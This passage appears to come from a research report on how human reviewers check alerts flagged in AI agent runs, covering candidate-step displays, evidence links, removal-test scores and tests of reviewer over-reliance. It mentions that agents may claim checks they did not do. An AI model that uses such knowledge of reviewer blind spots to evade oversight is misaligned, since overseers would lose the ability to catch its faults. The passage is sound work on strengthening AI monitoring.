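Showing reviewers several candidates helps when the first one is often wrong. In the invented example, a second group of five steps takes another 100 seconds to check, so including it saves time if it contains the fault in more than a sixth of the cases where the first group doesn't. The two groups together would then have to contain the fault in at least 47 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the first group alone. The root-cause method BARO is an extreme case, since on one set of software failures its first choice was usually wrong but its top three almost always included the true cause. None of the studies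 with people compared one candidate with several. Showing several might also reduce over-reliance by making it obvious that the method is unsure, but this is also untested.

Each candidate should come with the exact passage and a link to its place in the run. The final Magentic-UI study tested such links as part of a larger interface. The interface may have helped reviewers find errors faster, but they didn't catch more of them. The interface's yellow question mark for requirements with no evidence either way is worth copying. A safety display could also separate what someone has verified from what the agent only claimed, and include evidence that a step was harmless, such as a user's request for an upload.

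The result of the removal test could be shown in a single line, for example "Score without this step: 41. Score without a random step: 85. Alert threshold: 80." A reviewer could see from this that the alert depended on the step, but not that the step was harmful. Reviewers were not shown such a result in any of the studies. The closest was the style in Rajhans's study that stated what would change the recommendation. It led to more correct answers than written reasons did, but it also took the most time and had the highest workload rating.

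Reviewers also need the full run, because otherwise they can't recover from a wrong pointer. In the final Magentic-UI study, every participant used the written record at some point, compared with half in the previous study, where the summaries were less closely linked to the record. But the ContextBuddy result suggests that access to everything can cancel the benefit of a good selection, at least for novices. One compromise is to open the run at the step the pointer identifies, with the surrounding steps visible and the rest one click away.

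A reviewer could also record a first impression before seeing the pointer. Singh and colleagues note that delaying an AI's recommendation can reduce over-reliance but may lead experienced analysts to rely on the AI too little. Delaying the pointer would also lose much of the time it saves, so this approach probably suits serious alerts better than routine ones.

An operator can measure over-reliance by giving reviewers old alerts with known answers, including false alarms at their usual rate. Some reviewers would see a correct pointer, some a deliberately wrong one and some none. Comparing the reviewers who saw correct pointers with those who saw none would show how much a correct pointer helps. The group with wrong pointers would show how often reviewers accept them. This rate is an input to the cost model, and none of these studies measured it.
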